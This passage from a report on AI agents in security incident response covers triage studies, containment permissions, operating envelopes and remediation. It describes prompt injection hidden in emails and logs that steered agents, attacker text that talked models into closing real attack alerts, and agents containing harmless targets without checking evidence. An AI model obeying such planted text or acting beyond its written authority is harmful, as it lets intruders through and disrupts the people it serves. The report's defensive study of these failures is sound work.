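Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a company couldn't survive. Suppose a real intruder has a 1 per cent chance of stealing $20 million from the settlement account during the 20 minutes. That adds $180,000 to the cost of waiting, so the agent should disconnect the gateway at once. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it adds only $18,000, the total stays under $60,000 and the agent should ask an officer. Nobody at the company can tell which of those two estimates is right. Mistaken shutdowns can also cause rare but severe harm,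 such as losing a large merchant to a competitor or, in other industries, disabling a hospital system during surgery. When a rare outcome accounts for most of the expected loss, leadership should decide beforehand which disaster to guard against and set a fixed limit in writing, rather than let an agent recalculate the odds during the incident.

Finally, the derivation assumes the officer never refuses a true alarm. If she wrongly refuses a share *m* of them, and each refusal allows a further loss *L*, the left side becomes *p* × (*r* × *d* + *m* × *L*). If she refuses one true alarm in twenty and each refusal costs $500,000, waiting costs $58,500, almost as much as the $60,000 her check saves. An officer who has seen several false alarms in a week could easily refuse more than one true alarm in twenty.

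An officer is sometimes right to refuse to act on a true alarm. Disconnecting the gateway may cost $600,000, and an intruder who does $2,000 of damage a minute would need five hours to do that much. If an engineer can revoke the stolen credentials within an hour, the intruder does at most $120,000 of damage, and the officer should leave the gateway running.

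## Vulnerability assessment and impact analysis

The rule for when an agent should wait for an officer relies on several assessments. An agent can work out part of each from logs and configuration files, but the rest requires facts that only the people who run the system or the business know.

### Vulnerability assessment in four steps

The assessment at the payments company starts with an agent reading the gateway's configuration and finding that its administration page requires only a password from any machine on the office network. AI systems can now find such weaknesses quickly. In 2026 the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a review of how firms use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Firms told the regulator they were discovering weaknesses faster than they could respond to them. The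 review records what firms reported, gives no error rates and sets no new rules.

Someone must then check whether an attacker could exploit the weakness in this organization. The agent can read the firewall rules, trace a route from the laptop to the gateway and try the login on a test copy. It can't see a safeguard that nobody wrote down, such as a clerk who telephones each merchant before accepting a new bank account. Firms told the FCA that models without enough context produce many findings that are technically possible but hard to validate. The firms still relied on specialists to decide which findings were real and relevant. Even when specialists rejected a large share, the rest could overload the teams that make repairs.

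Checking whether anyone has already exploited the weakness requires searching the logs. An empty result could mean that nobody used the password-only page or that the gateway deletes its login records after a week, and the system's owner knows which explanation is correct.

The last step is to rank the weakness against others. On its own, the password-only page might rate low because outsiders can't reach the office network. A flaw in the laptop's software might also rate low, because the laptop holds no card data. But an attacker who uses both can reach the gateway. Firms told the FCA that frontier models can chain low-rated flaws like this, and several now give more weight to the disruption a whole attack path would cause than to each flaw's own rating. An agent can trace such a path, but the firms left specialists to set priorities.

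### What records show about impact

Impact analysis raises five questions, and for each of them the records run out at a different point.

| Question | What an agent can establish from records | What an owner has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems has the incident affected? | Machines and accounts that the session touched | Systems missing from the inventory |
| Which services depend on them? | Connections in traffic logs and configuration | Manual fallbacks, and which services matter tonight |
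| What data could the intruder reach? | Permissions, and the files and tables opened | Whether a table holds real card numbers or test data |
| Which customers suffer? | Merchants whose payments pass through the gateway | A pharmacy that has no other way to take payment |
| How much money is at stake? | Payment volume and fees at this hour | Penalties, merchants likely to leave, losses that fall on others |

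The answers in the middle column can also be wrong. *Causely* (2026), a software vendor's benchmark of its own product, reports that an agent's accuracy on impact analysis was 75 per cent without the product and 91.7 per cent with it. Those tests used the technical records of running services, which don't contain a merchant's contract or its plans for a weekend sale. In one case the agent was asked for the root cause when nothing was wrong with the system, and it blamed a restart that had happened 74 minutes earlier.

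### Missed attacks and false alarms in alert triage

Alert triage is the first sorting of alerts into those to close and those to investigate. It can fail by closing an alert about a real attack or by escalating a harmless one. Three recent tests count these two errors separately.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack. The agents received 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, and had to search for the evidence themselves. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's own product for Microsoft. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to sort reported emails with or without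 the agent's help, then calculated the results for the product's normal use, in which nobody reads the emails the agent clears.

| Test | Attacks missed | False alarms | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, best of five common agent designs | 40.4% of 225 alerts | 1 of 1,022 harmless alerts | Other designs; no people |
| Tsegai and colleagues, their own design | 3.1% of 225 alerts | About 12 of 1,022 | The five designs; no people |
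| Canale, model free to close alerts | 31–44% of 39 detected attacks | About 3 a day, down from 33 | Same alerts without the model |
| Canale, model limited by fixed rules | None of 127 detected attacks in three simulations; four attacks in three later ones | About 6 a day, down from 18 in the first three | Same alerts without the model |
| Bono, analysts alone | 21% of malicious emails | 58% of emails flagged | This is the control group |
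| Bono, analysts with an agent set to 80% precision and recall | 30% of malicious emails | 12% of emails flagged | Analysts alone |

The percentages come from different alerts and different definitions of an attack, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But they show that the number of false alarms a system raises is a poor guide to how many attacks it misses. The best common design in the first row raised one false alarm but missed two in five attack alerts. An agent that closed every alert in that test would have been right 82 per cent of the time. In Bono's trial, the agent cut false alarms sharply, but the difference in missed emails was small enough to be due to chance. His analysts did better on the real emails, where the agent made no mistakes.

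Tsegai and colleagues traced many of the misses to searches that returned nothing. One common design, which chooses each search based on the results of the last, closed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when no search returned a record, and 30.3 per cent when at least one did. The agents treated a lack of results as evidence that there was no attack. Asking an agent to check its own work didn't help. In the two designs that included a self-review, the reviews corrected 41 wrong verdicts and overturned 211 right ones.

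In their own design, one agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. To close an alert, the third agent needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or a search complete enough to justify stopping. The designers measured the 3.1 per cent themselves, on a recording from which they had also taken separate alerts to develop the design. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an attacker scanning a web server. The design missed four of the other five, including one in which the attacker gained extra privileges. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but a stolen administrator's password has more in common with those five than with the 220. On a second recording with more varied attacks, the design missed one attack alert in 20.

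Fixed rules explain only part of the improvement in Canale's simulation. The rules sent every alert above a set risk score to analysts and let the model close others only at 90 per cent confidence or more. The model still closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack. Those attacks were not missed, because the earlier stages had raised several alerts for each one. A company that copied the rules but generated only one alert per attack would probably miss more attacks.

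Agents do much better when someone else has collected the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a test by Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, gave models alerts together with the relevant network recording. GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in another. Tsegai and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4.1, so the gap between the two results may partly reflect the difference in models. Whole investigations were harder. Across 25 training scenarios, the best of 11 models answered about 82 per cent of the questions correctly, but it got every question right in only eight scenarios. A wrong answer to an early question often led to wrong answers later. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

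### Right causes without enough evidence

Root-cause diagnosis means identifying what caused a failure. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, tested 11 models on 754 faults planted in an online shop and a ticket-booking system. In one case, a user reports a failed payment, and the agent has to discover that the payment service depends on the order service, then find in the order service's logs that its database is rejecting all attempts to save data. The highest scores for naming both the faulty component and the type of fault were 78 per cent on the shop and 68 per cent on the booking system. The study had no human comparison group.

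In about three cases in ten, GPT-5 diagnosed the cause correctly without collecting all the evidence for it. An officer who reads such a diagnosis can't tell whether it was a lucky guess.

*OpsAgent* (2025) reports much higher accuracy from a live system. Its developers ran the agent in Lenovo's data centres for 53 days, and it correctly diagnosed 84 per cent of 10,492 incidents. It was right on 97 per cent of routine faults such as a full disk, which made up about 70 per cent of the total, and on 54 per cent of the rest. The developers say the work used to take three engineers about two and a half hours, but they had no control group and don't report how often the engineers were wrong. On a public benchmark that gave it less information about each incident, the same system fully solved only 16.5 per cent of cases.

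The Lenovo engineers confirmed each diagnosis by trying the repair. If the repair failed, the agent tried again, up to three times on the hard cases. This is reasonable for a full disk, but during a break-in, a wrong repair can destroy evidence or alert the intruder.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a more basic mistake by agents that work from a written incident report: they repeat the visible consequence as though it were the cause. In its example, a model blamed failed file uploads on an unspecified "backend service, API, or database", when the cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic. The automatic scoring still gave the answer high marks because it matched the description of what users had seen.

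### What the agent hands to a decision-maker

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic of these studies. The researchers spent 14 months in a university's security centre and built an agent that can read the centre's systems but can't change them. The agent looks up addresses, works out which device and person an alert concerns, and drafts the report. It leaves the decision to an analyst, who uses local knowledge of the university's systems and people. Analysts reused the agent's output in more than 90 per cent of cases, and its heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time. The study had no control group, and the time savings rest partly on analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work takes. It also doesn't show how often the reused output was wrong. Analysts used the agent's work more readily once it came with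 evidence they could check, including screenshots of each lookup.

The payments company can use the same division and specify what each finding must contain. The agent states one claim and attaches the original records rather than a summary. It lists the searches it ran, including those that returned nothing. It separates visible effects, such as failed payments, from what it thinks caused them. It also states how confident it is, what it couldn't establish, and who could establish it.

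The confidence figure shouldn't just be the number the model writes in its answer. The small models that Canale trained for triage gave 90 per cent confidence in every answer, because every training example had that figure. He suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text and calibrating it on alerts kept back from training, but he didn't test this.

At 02:20 the officer might receive these four findings instead of four confident sentences. The confidence figures are invented, and each is conditional on the claims above it being true.

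| Claim | Evidence attached | Confidence | Not established | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the administrator is using the credentials | First night login in 90 days, from a laptop new to this account | 90% | Whether the administrator planned maintenance; the agent can't open the calendar | Engineer on duty |
| The credentials allow changes to payment routes | The gateway's permission list | 99% | Whether a change needs a second person's approval | Gateway engineer |
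| The intruder can divert payments before anyone revokes the credentials | Log of route changes, empty so far | 60% | When a changed route takes effect | Head of payments |
| Isolating the laptop would not stop the intruder | The administration page accepts the password from any office machine | 90% | Whether the intruder can reach another machine | Engineer on duty |

The four figures multiply to give about a 48 per cent chance that the whole argument for disconnecting the gateway holds. The officer can also see that the third claim is the weakest and whom to ring about it. Suppose the head of payments tells her that a changed route has no effect until the company sends its settlement file to the banks at 04:00. An engineer then has time to revoke the credentials before then, and the payments can keep running. The agent couldn't have worked this out if nobody had recorded the settlement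 time where it could read it.

### Who accepts the business impact

The head of payments is the named owner of the gateway's business impact. She accepts the estimates of what an hour's outage and an hour with an intruder would cost, and both go into the rule for choosing between the agent and the officer. Accepting an estimate means she has checked what it includes and will explain it afterwards. She can accept a standing table of costs by hour and day, and the agent can look up the right row, so she doesn't need to be awake for every alert. She or her deputy is contacted only on unusual nights, for example when a large merchant is holding a sale. If neither answers, the officer should see the figure marked as not accepted for that night.

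Some findings need a second assessment before anyone relies on them. The company can write the conditions down:

- The agent wants to close an alert about the gateway, and its searches returned nothing.
- Something that the agent couldn't establish would reverse its recommendation.
- The finding supports an action reserved for an officer, such as disconnecting the gateway.
- Two or more low-rated weaknesses lie on one route to the gateway.
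- The facts have changed since the finding, for example because someone has isolated the laptop.

These conditions apply to the gateway and shouldn't delay isolating the laptop.

Whoever makes the second assessment has to start from the evidence rather than from the first agent's reasoning. In the design by Tsegai and colleagues, the deciding agent overturned 31 verdicts in the main test and was right every time, a much better record than that of the self-reviews. But all the agents ran on one model and saw only what the investigating agent had retrieved. On the second recording, they missed the attack because they all reached the same verdict from the same incomplete evidence. For the gateway, a second agent is enough to reopen an alert, but an engineer should query the log of route changes herself before the company stops every merchant's sales.

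### Why an assessment needs an owner when it changes nothing

A policy that covers only actions will overlook the agent's most common decision, closing an alert. If the agent had concluded at 02:10 that the administrator was working late, it would have closed the alert without changing any system or waking anyone. No approval rule would have applied, because there was no action to approve. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so an intruder behind it can carry on.

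Having people read everything the agent clears is a weak remedy because of automation bias. Bono found that when the agent wrongly cleared malicious emails, analysts who saw its verdict missed 46 per cent of them, against 17 per cent for analysts working alone. He takes this as support for letting the product close the emails it clears without anyone reading them. That may be sensible for phishing reports, which arrive by the hundred, but it makes the agent's verdict final. Someone must then be accountable for which kinds of alert the agent may close, and for finding out how many of those alerts were real attacks.

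Assessments also remain in use after the incident ends. In January the agent rates the password-only page as low risk because only office machines can reach it, and the repair goes to the bottom of the list. In March an engineer opens the office network to a supplier. The rating is now wrong, but nothing in the gateway has changed, so no alert will sound. The weakness stays at the bottom of the list unless its owner hears about the supplier and asks for a new assessment.

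## Containment under written conditions

The payments company must decide well before 02:10 whether an agent may isolate a laptop while the staff are asleep. Pre-authorization is permission that a person gives before an incident for a defined action under defined conditions. When those conditions hold, the agent takes the action without asking.

Official guidance allows automatic containment but doesn't require it. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations consider configuring their technology to contain some incidents automatically, for example by quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated repair network. They also suggest considering whether outside companies may act automatically, such as an internet provider that filters a large flood of hostile traffic. But they firmly recommend that incident handlers be able to choose containment actions by hand, either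 instead of the automatic ones or in addition to them.

Canale's simulation gives a reason to keep both automated containment and human review. When the system acted on the model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks at a median of 8.9 minutes, and people reviewed six alerts a day. Two of the system's 16 daily actions affected harmless activity. Sending every alert to a person contained 32 attacks at a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. These times come from modelled queues rather than working analysts, but a company that automates containment will still need people for the attacks that never meet the written conditions.

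### From extra authentication to cutting off a service

The company can choose among at least five kinds of containment. The table lists them roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Action | At the payments company | Harm if the alarm is false | Why it might not stop an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra authentication | The administrator must confirm the login on a phone | A short delay, or a lockout if the phone is out of reach | The intruder has the phone or has taken over an open session |
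| Reduced privileges | The account can read the gateway's settings but not change them | Planned maintenance stops halfway | The intruder only wants to copy data |
| Isolating one computer | The laptop loses every connection except the one engineers use to manage it | One person can't work | The password works from other machines |
| Disabling an account | Nobody can log in with the administrator's credentials | The administrator and any program using the account stop | The intruder has a second account |
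| Cutting off a service | The gateway loses all its connections | No merchant can take a card payment | The intruder has already copied the data |

In a webcast that SC Media reported on, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks argued for starting near the top of this table. He would have software reduce privileges or require extra authentication while an analyst investigates, because quarantining a computer or disabling an account is very disruptive when the alarm is false. His employer sells products that do this, and he offered no measurements, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

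Milder actions also depend on fewer findings. The case for disconnecting the gateway rested on four findings, and the chance that all four were true was about 48 per cent. Isolating the laptop depends only on the first, that someone else is using the credentials, which the agent considered 90 per cent likely. Reducing the account's privileges depends on the first two, and the chance that both are true is about 89 per cent.

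The number of people a containment action affects can change where it ranks in order of harm. Disabling one clerk's account does less harm than isolating the computer that prints every merchant's statements. Requiring extra authentication is trivial for one person, but it can stop a whole company if everyone is asked at once and some of them can't complete it.

### False containment at Cloudflare and Microsoft

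On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare employee was handling a complaint about a phishing site on R2, the company's storage service. The employee meant to block the site but disabled the R2 Gateway, the production service that handles requests to R2. Cloudflare (2025) reported that all operations on R2 failed for 59 minutes and that other products relying on it, including video and image services, had significant failures. According to InfoQ (2025), customers could not upload or download files.

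A person made the decision while handling a routine complaint, with no AI agent involved, so requiring human approval wouldn't necessarily have helped. Cloudflare blamed human error and weak validation, and SC Media quotes the company as calling the incident a failure of "system level controls (first and foremost)" and then of training. A control that blocked anyone, human or AI, from disabling a production service in response to a complaint about one site would have prevented the outage.

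The second case was an automatic lockout. In April 2025, administrators at many organizations found legitimate users locked out of Microsoft Entra ID, the service that handles their logins. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* attributes the lockouts to a new Microsoft application that wrongly flagged users as high risk. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* adds that some affected accounts had passwords that were not used anywhere else, which made a leak unlikely.

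According to Cybersecurity News, Microsoft said it had mistakenly logged some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in without a password. It cancelled those tokens as a precaution, which generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft said these alerts occurred between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April. But *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that one administrator traced a block on their own account to 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April, about a minute after the new application appeared in their organization's directory. The dates don't match, and TechRadar notes that Microsoft gave users differing explanations, so it remains unclear how much each cause contributed.

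If Microsoft's account is right, a protective action triggered alerts that looked like evidence of an attack. An agent that reads such alerts could disable more accounts, cause more failed logins, and treat those as further proof. The payments company should therefore not count the effects of its own containment as evidence for more containment.

### SecODD's operating envelope

An operating envelope is the written set of systems, times, data and actions within which an AI agent may act. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, take the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers define the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. They define the envelope for a security agent as

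ODD ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

where *A* is the set of asset types, such as laptops or accounts, *T* the set of time periods, *D* the levels of data sensitivity and *P* the possible responses. The multiplication signs mean every combination of one item from each set, and the envelope is whichever of those combinations the organization allows. With three asset types, two time periods, two levels of data and five responses, the payments company would have 60 combinations to allow or refuse. It could let the agent isolate laptops at any time but disable accounts only when no maintenance is under way.

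Kang and colleagues illustrate the definition with an envelope for a company's security team.

| Part | The agent may act on or use | Outside its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside production; accounts in a sandbox | Production access roles; services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved periods of little change | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes |
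| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Cancel credentials across the whole organization; change policies that affect other organizations |

Some exclusions have exceptions. For example, isolating a production system needs two approvals, and a session that touches sensitive data needs explicit pre-authorization. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent only proposes actions. The table is easier to write than a list of 60 combinations, but it treats the four parts separately. A company that wants to allow one response during maintenance and refuse another has to write that combination down.

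A fixed envelope can be too narrow in an emergency, so Kang and colleagues add a predicate, or true-or-false condition, Φ(*ω*, *c*). Here *ω* is a combination of asset, time, data and response, and *c* is what the system can observe about the situation, such as the severity of the incident. In their example, a severe sign of ransomware together with fresh proof that a machine's software is genuine could temporarily let the agent isolate a production system. The formal definition applies Φ only to combinations already in the envelope, so it would not widen the envelope. But their audit rule passes any action that satisfies either the envelope or Φ, which shows that they meant Φ to allow actions outside the envelope.

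This is the riskiest part of the design because the agent gains authority when people are under the most pressure and an attacker has the most reason to fake the signs of an emergency. The example doesn't specify how severe the signs must be or when the extra authority ends, and an organization that uses such a condition has to set both in advance.

The framework also puts the agent in one of four control states:

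- In the advisory state, the agent proposes an action and a person approves it.
- In the reversible automated state, it acts by itself if the organization can undo the action within a set time, such as a few minutes for a quarantined computer.
- In the high-impact automated state, it takes pre-authorized actions with serious effects, such as freezing the account that a critical program runs under, and people must review them afterwards.
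- In the halt state, an operator has suspended the agent and cut its authority to a minimum.

The envelope determines what the agent may do, and the agent's state determines how freely it may act within those limits. Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can change the agent's state. The framework also includes an estimate of whether a qualified person could step in before an action takes effect.

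### A false ransomware alarm during a migration

Kang and colleagues test the framework on a hypothetical false alarm. An agent in the reversible state detects files being renamed in bulk on a critical application server, a common sign of ransomware. It disconnects the server, ends its sessions and freezes its service account. But the renaming was part of an approved migration, so customers lose a service unnecessarily.

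Their audit finds that the logs were complete, a person could have overridden the agent in time, and the rollback worked. The only failure was that nobody had connected the envelope to the schedule of planned changes. A company could therefore meet most of the usual demands for oversight and still have the same outage.

Three remedies have been proposed. The agent should return to the advisory state when information about planned changes is missing. It should wait for two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything, and it should lose its authority to act alone after repeated false alarms on the same type of critical system.

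The second remedy is harder to apply than it sounds, because a migration may rename thousands of files and also cause a surge in disk activity, so two alarms can have one innocent cause. A better second sign would be something a migration wouldn't produce, such as a ransom note or a program the company has never installed. Attackers can exploit the first remedy by striking during a migration, when the agent has to ask before acting. That risk may be acceptable for a critical server if someone is awake to answer.

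The audit misses another problem in this case. The agent froze a critical system's service account in the reversible state, although the framework uses such a freeze as its example of a high-impact action. The agent had bundled the freeze with two milder actions, and the whole bundle received the milder classification. An organization should classify each action separately and use the most disruptive one to determine the state.

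The evaluation is entirely analytic. Kang and colleagues chose the assumptions of the case and applied their own rules to them, and they present no measurements from a working security team. The exercise shows how an auditor could use the framework, but we can't determine from it how many false containments the framework would prevent or how many real attacks it would let through.

### Two authority entries

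An authority entry records one action that an agent may take and the conditions for taking it. The laptop entry lets the agent isolate the machine. The gateway entry lets the agent hold changes to payment routes, the settings that determine which bank account receives each merchant's money. Card payments continue, and the officer still decides whether to disconnect the gateway. All times and limits in the table are illustrative.

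| Field | Laptop | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Isolate the laptop, leaving only the connection that engineers use to manage it | Hold all changes to payment routes and end the suspect administrator's session |
| Trigger | A night login to an administrator's account from a laptop new to that account | The same login opens a session that can change payment routes |
| Evidence | The login service's own record and a live signal from the laptop's security software | The login record, the gateway's list of sessions and permissions, and a change calendar that shows no approved work |
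| Scope | One staff laptop, never a server or the laptop of anyone handling the incident | Route changes and one session; the agent may not disconnect the gateway |
| Rate limit | Three laptops an hour and ten a day, counted across all agents | One hold in 24 hours |
| Duration | Four hours, then the engineer on duty renews or releases it; without an answer, the laptop stays isolated | Six hours, then the hold ends unless the officer renews it |
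| Rollback | One command reconnects the laptop; an engineer tests it monthly on a spare | An engineer releases the held changes after the head of payments confirms them; staff rehearse this quarterly on the test copy |
| Person informed | The engineer on duty at once, and the laptop's user by telephone | The officer and the head of payments at once, and their deputies after ten minutes without an answer |
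| Expiry | Six months after signature, or when the agent's model or the security software changes | Three months after signature, or when the gateway's software or settlement times change |

Even if each act of containment has a limited duration, a permission without an expiry date can outlast the facts that justified it. For example, if the company moved from one settlement a day at 04:00 to one every hour, a six-hour hold would keep changes out of six settlements instead of at most one, and someone would have to reconsider whether to allow it.

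The agent could usually ask an officer before placing a hold, because a changed route has no effect until the settlement file leaves at 04:00. But if the alert came at 03:50, an officer who took 20 minutes to answer would be too late. A wrong hold mainly harms merchants who have just changed banks, because their money may go to an old account or arrive late, but it does far less harm than stopping every sale.

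The agent can check the change calendar to see whether the administrator was doing planned maintenance, which it couldn't determine at 02:10. If the calendar is unavailable, the agent has to ask before holding route changes. It can still isolate the laptop, since that was worthwhile even when the alert was very unlikely to be true. A lack of answer has different effects in the two entries because leaving a laptop isolated interrupts one person's work, while an indefinite hold affects more merchants each day. After six hours, the day staff are normally available to renew the hold.

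The rate limit caps the damage from a repeated mistake. If a wrongly isolated laptop costs $500, the faulty update that flagged 300 laptops in the call centre could cost $150,000. With a limit of ten a day, the agent could cause at most $5,000 of that loss before someone had to approve more. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) takes a similar approach in a simulator, with separate budgets for downtime, for responses without clear evidence of malice, and for firewall changes. A run passes only if it stays within all three. The downtime budget of 50 machine restorations per run is a stress-test setting, and a real organization would derive its own from service targets, change rules and the capacity of its analysts.

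A limit can also help an attacker, who could set off three false alarms and then use a fourth laptop. So when the agent reaches its limit, it must ring someone at once rather than wait for the hour to pass. The company should count actions across all its agents, because otherwise four agents, each with a limit of three, could isolate twelve laptops in an hour.

### Enforcing an entry outside the model

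Two mechanisms outside the model can enforce both entries. If the company instead pasted the entries into the agent's instructions and told it to obey them, the model would weigh that text along with everything else it reads, and might misread it or find an exception.

The first is permissions. The agent's account should be able to isolate staff laptops and hold route changes but have no credentials for disconnecting the gateway. The second is an ordinary program that checks the agent's requests against the entry. It looks up the target, counts recent actions, checks the time and runs the evidence queries itself rather than accepting the agent's description of the results. If every condition holds, the program carries out the action. The agent can't edit the program, the entry or the count.

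*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) shows why the evidence check shouldn't be left to the agent. It tested four models in 40 simulated incidents each, in which an attacker moved from a phishing email towards stealing data. The models could isolate computers, block internet domains and reset users' accounts. They identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against harmless targets.

| Model | Incidents with at least one containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Containment actions that followed a check of trusted evidence about the target |
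|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

GPT-5.2 typically took its first containment action at step 4 of 15, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about step 11. Models that waited longer made mistakes in fewer incidents, but even the one that waited longest skipped the check for most of its actions. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as current error rates. The set-up may also have encouraged action, because the instructions listed every containment tool with examples and the scoring didn't penalize failing to contain an attack. Barnes had no human comparison group. A program that refuses any request without the required evidence would have blocked the unchecked actions from any of the models.

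The program must also distinguish evidence that an attacker can write from other evidence. Barnes hid instructions in the emails and logs the agents had to read. Obvious commands to the agent affected at most 7 per cent of incidents, but instructions that fitted the surrounding context affected 15 to 25 per cent, depending on the model.

An attacker's text can also persuade an agent to do nothing. In Canale's tests, plain commands rarely worked, while believable explanations for suspicious activity often did. An automated attacker allowed eight attempts got a lightweight Gemini model to close 56 per cent of the attacks it would otherwise have escalated. Fixed rules on what the model could close reduced this to 30 per cent. The stronger Gemini 4 was fooled 17 per cent of the time, or 8 per cent with the rules.

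Canale's complete system did better because it had several sources of evidence. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. The model closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attacks is a small sample, but the same principle can be applied to the two entries. A program name on the laptop may prompt the agent to investigate, but it can't trigger or prevent isolation. A maintenance record counts only if a second person approved it before the alert, because an intruder with the administrator's password could add one to the calendar.

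Trusted records don't remove the problem completely. An attacker with a stolen password could log in from a chosen laptop just to have the agent isolate it. The login record would be accurate and every condition would hold, so only the limits on scope and rate would keep the damage small.

### A rule engine with a language model beside it

In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that gives the language model no authority over containment. They designed it for universities and schools, where many people may share one internet address and blocking that address can cut them all off.

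The system divides the work among four parties. A rule engine sets an alert's severity and chooses a playbook based on the alert's type and frequency. A language model running on the organization's own computer explains the alert and suggests what to investigate. An administrator approves or rejects medium-risk responses. Only a separate response engine can change the firewall.

High-risk alerts can go straight to containment if policy and safety checks allow it, and the model writes its analysis afterwards. Low-risk alerts go on a watchlist, where repeated activity can raise their priority. The system checks the source address against a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives and again just before it acts, in case someone has added the address in the meantime. The response engine can set its firewall rules to expire and can also undo them.

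Huynh and colleagues fed the system simulated alerts on a single computer. All 96 functional tests gave the expected result, including 30 in which the rule engine had to choose the right severity and playbook at or near a threshold. The system also processed 100 alerts from protected addresses in 14 seconds without duplicating a task or creating a firewall rule. These tests show that the software followed its rules, but not whether the rules were good. The researchers set the thresholds themselves and didn't measure how often the system would block harmless users on a real network.

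They also ran ten invented cases three times each, with and without the language model. Using only the rules and a fixed library of guidance, all 30 outputs met the automatic checks. With the model added, only 18 did, the safeguards had to correct every output, and the analysis took about 38 seconds longer. The comparison favoured the rules because they already covered every kind of case tested, and because the model was very small, with about 1.5 billion parameters. A current frontier model would probably write better analyses. But for a familiar alert with a prepared response, the company may gain little by waiting for any model before it acts.

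The system records each approval separately from the result of the approved action. Suppose the payments company's officer approves disabling the administrator's account at 02:25, but the login service doesn't respond. If the only record were a field marked "approved", the next engineer could think the account was disabled. Separate records show her that the officer gave permission and that the action failed.

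The same distinction matters if the system crashes partway through an action. On restarting, it checks whether the expected firewall rule exists and, if so, marks the action as complete without repeating it. If it can't confirm what happened, it places the incident in a state called SAFETY_HOLD for someone to examine, because repeating the action could create duplicate or conflicting rules. Each outcome was tested once and occurred as intended. During a real intrusion, however, an incident in SAFETY_HOLD may mean that nothing is containing the attacker, so the payments company would need the system to call the engineer on duty as soon as it enters that state.

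## Remediation and return to service

By 03:15 the agent has isolated the laptop and put changes to payment routes on hold, and card payments continue. The gateway's administration page still accepts a password alone from any office machine, so the agent drafts a change that also requires a code from the administrator's phone. It sends the officer one line, "Fix ready, all tests passed. Apply?" If she answers yes, she approves the code, accepts the agent's choice of tests, and lets the new software run on the gateway that handles every merchant's payments. Her colleagues may then treat the incident as over, although nobody has checked whether the intruder has another way in.

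### Five decisions behind one approval

The company can avoid this by recording five decisions separately.

| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a fix | The agent | The cause that the fix removes, the exact change, and what else uses the changed code |
| Accepting the tests | The gateway engineer | The original attack fails on a test copy, ordinary payments succeed, and an engineer has read the change |
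| Deploying the fix | The officer, or the agent under a written entry if the reach is small | Accepted tests, a rehearsed rollback, no conflicting work in the change calendar |
| Removing the intruder's access | The incident lead | Every account, session, key and program that the intruder used or created, taken from the original logs |
| Returning the service | The head of payments | Results of the other four, payment records that match the banks', and a set period of normal operation |

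In a small company, one person may make several of these decisions. Recording each decision separately still helps, because that person can accept the tests at 03:15 and leave deployment until the day staff arrive. The agent can propose fixes freely, but it should offer at least one alternative to new code, such as switching off the administration page until morning, so that the officer has options besides accepting the agent's patch or doing nothing.

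### What tests of AI-written patches have found

The largest trial of automatic patching was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68 per cent of the total and 80 per cent of those they found). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them, all in Java programs. CyberScoop reported that they patched none of the six in C. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a later analysis of the competition's records, counted 25 such flaws and patches for 12 of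 them.

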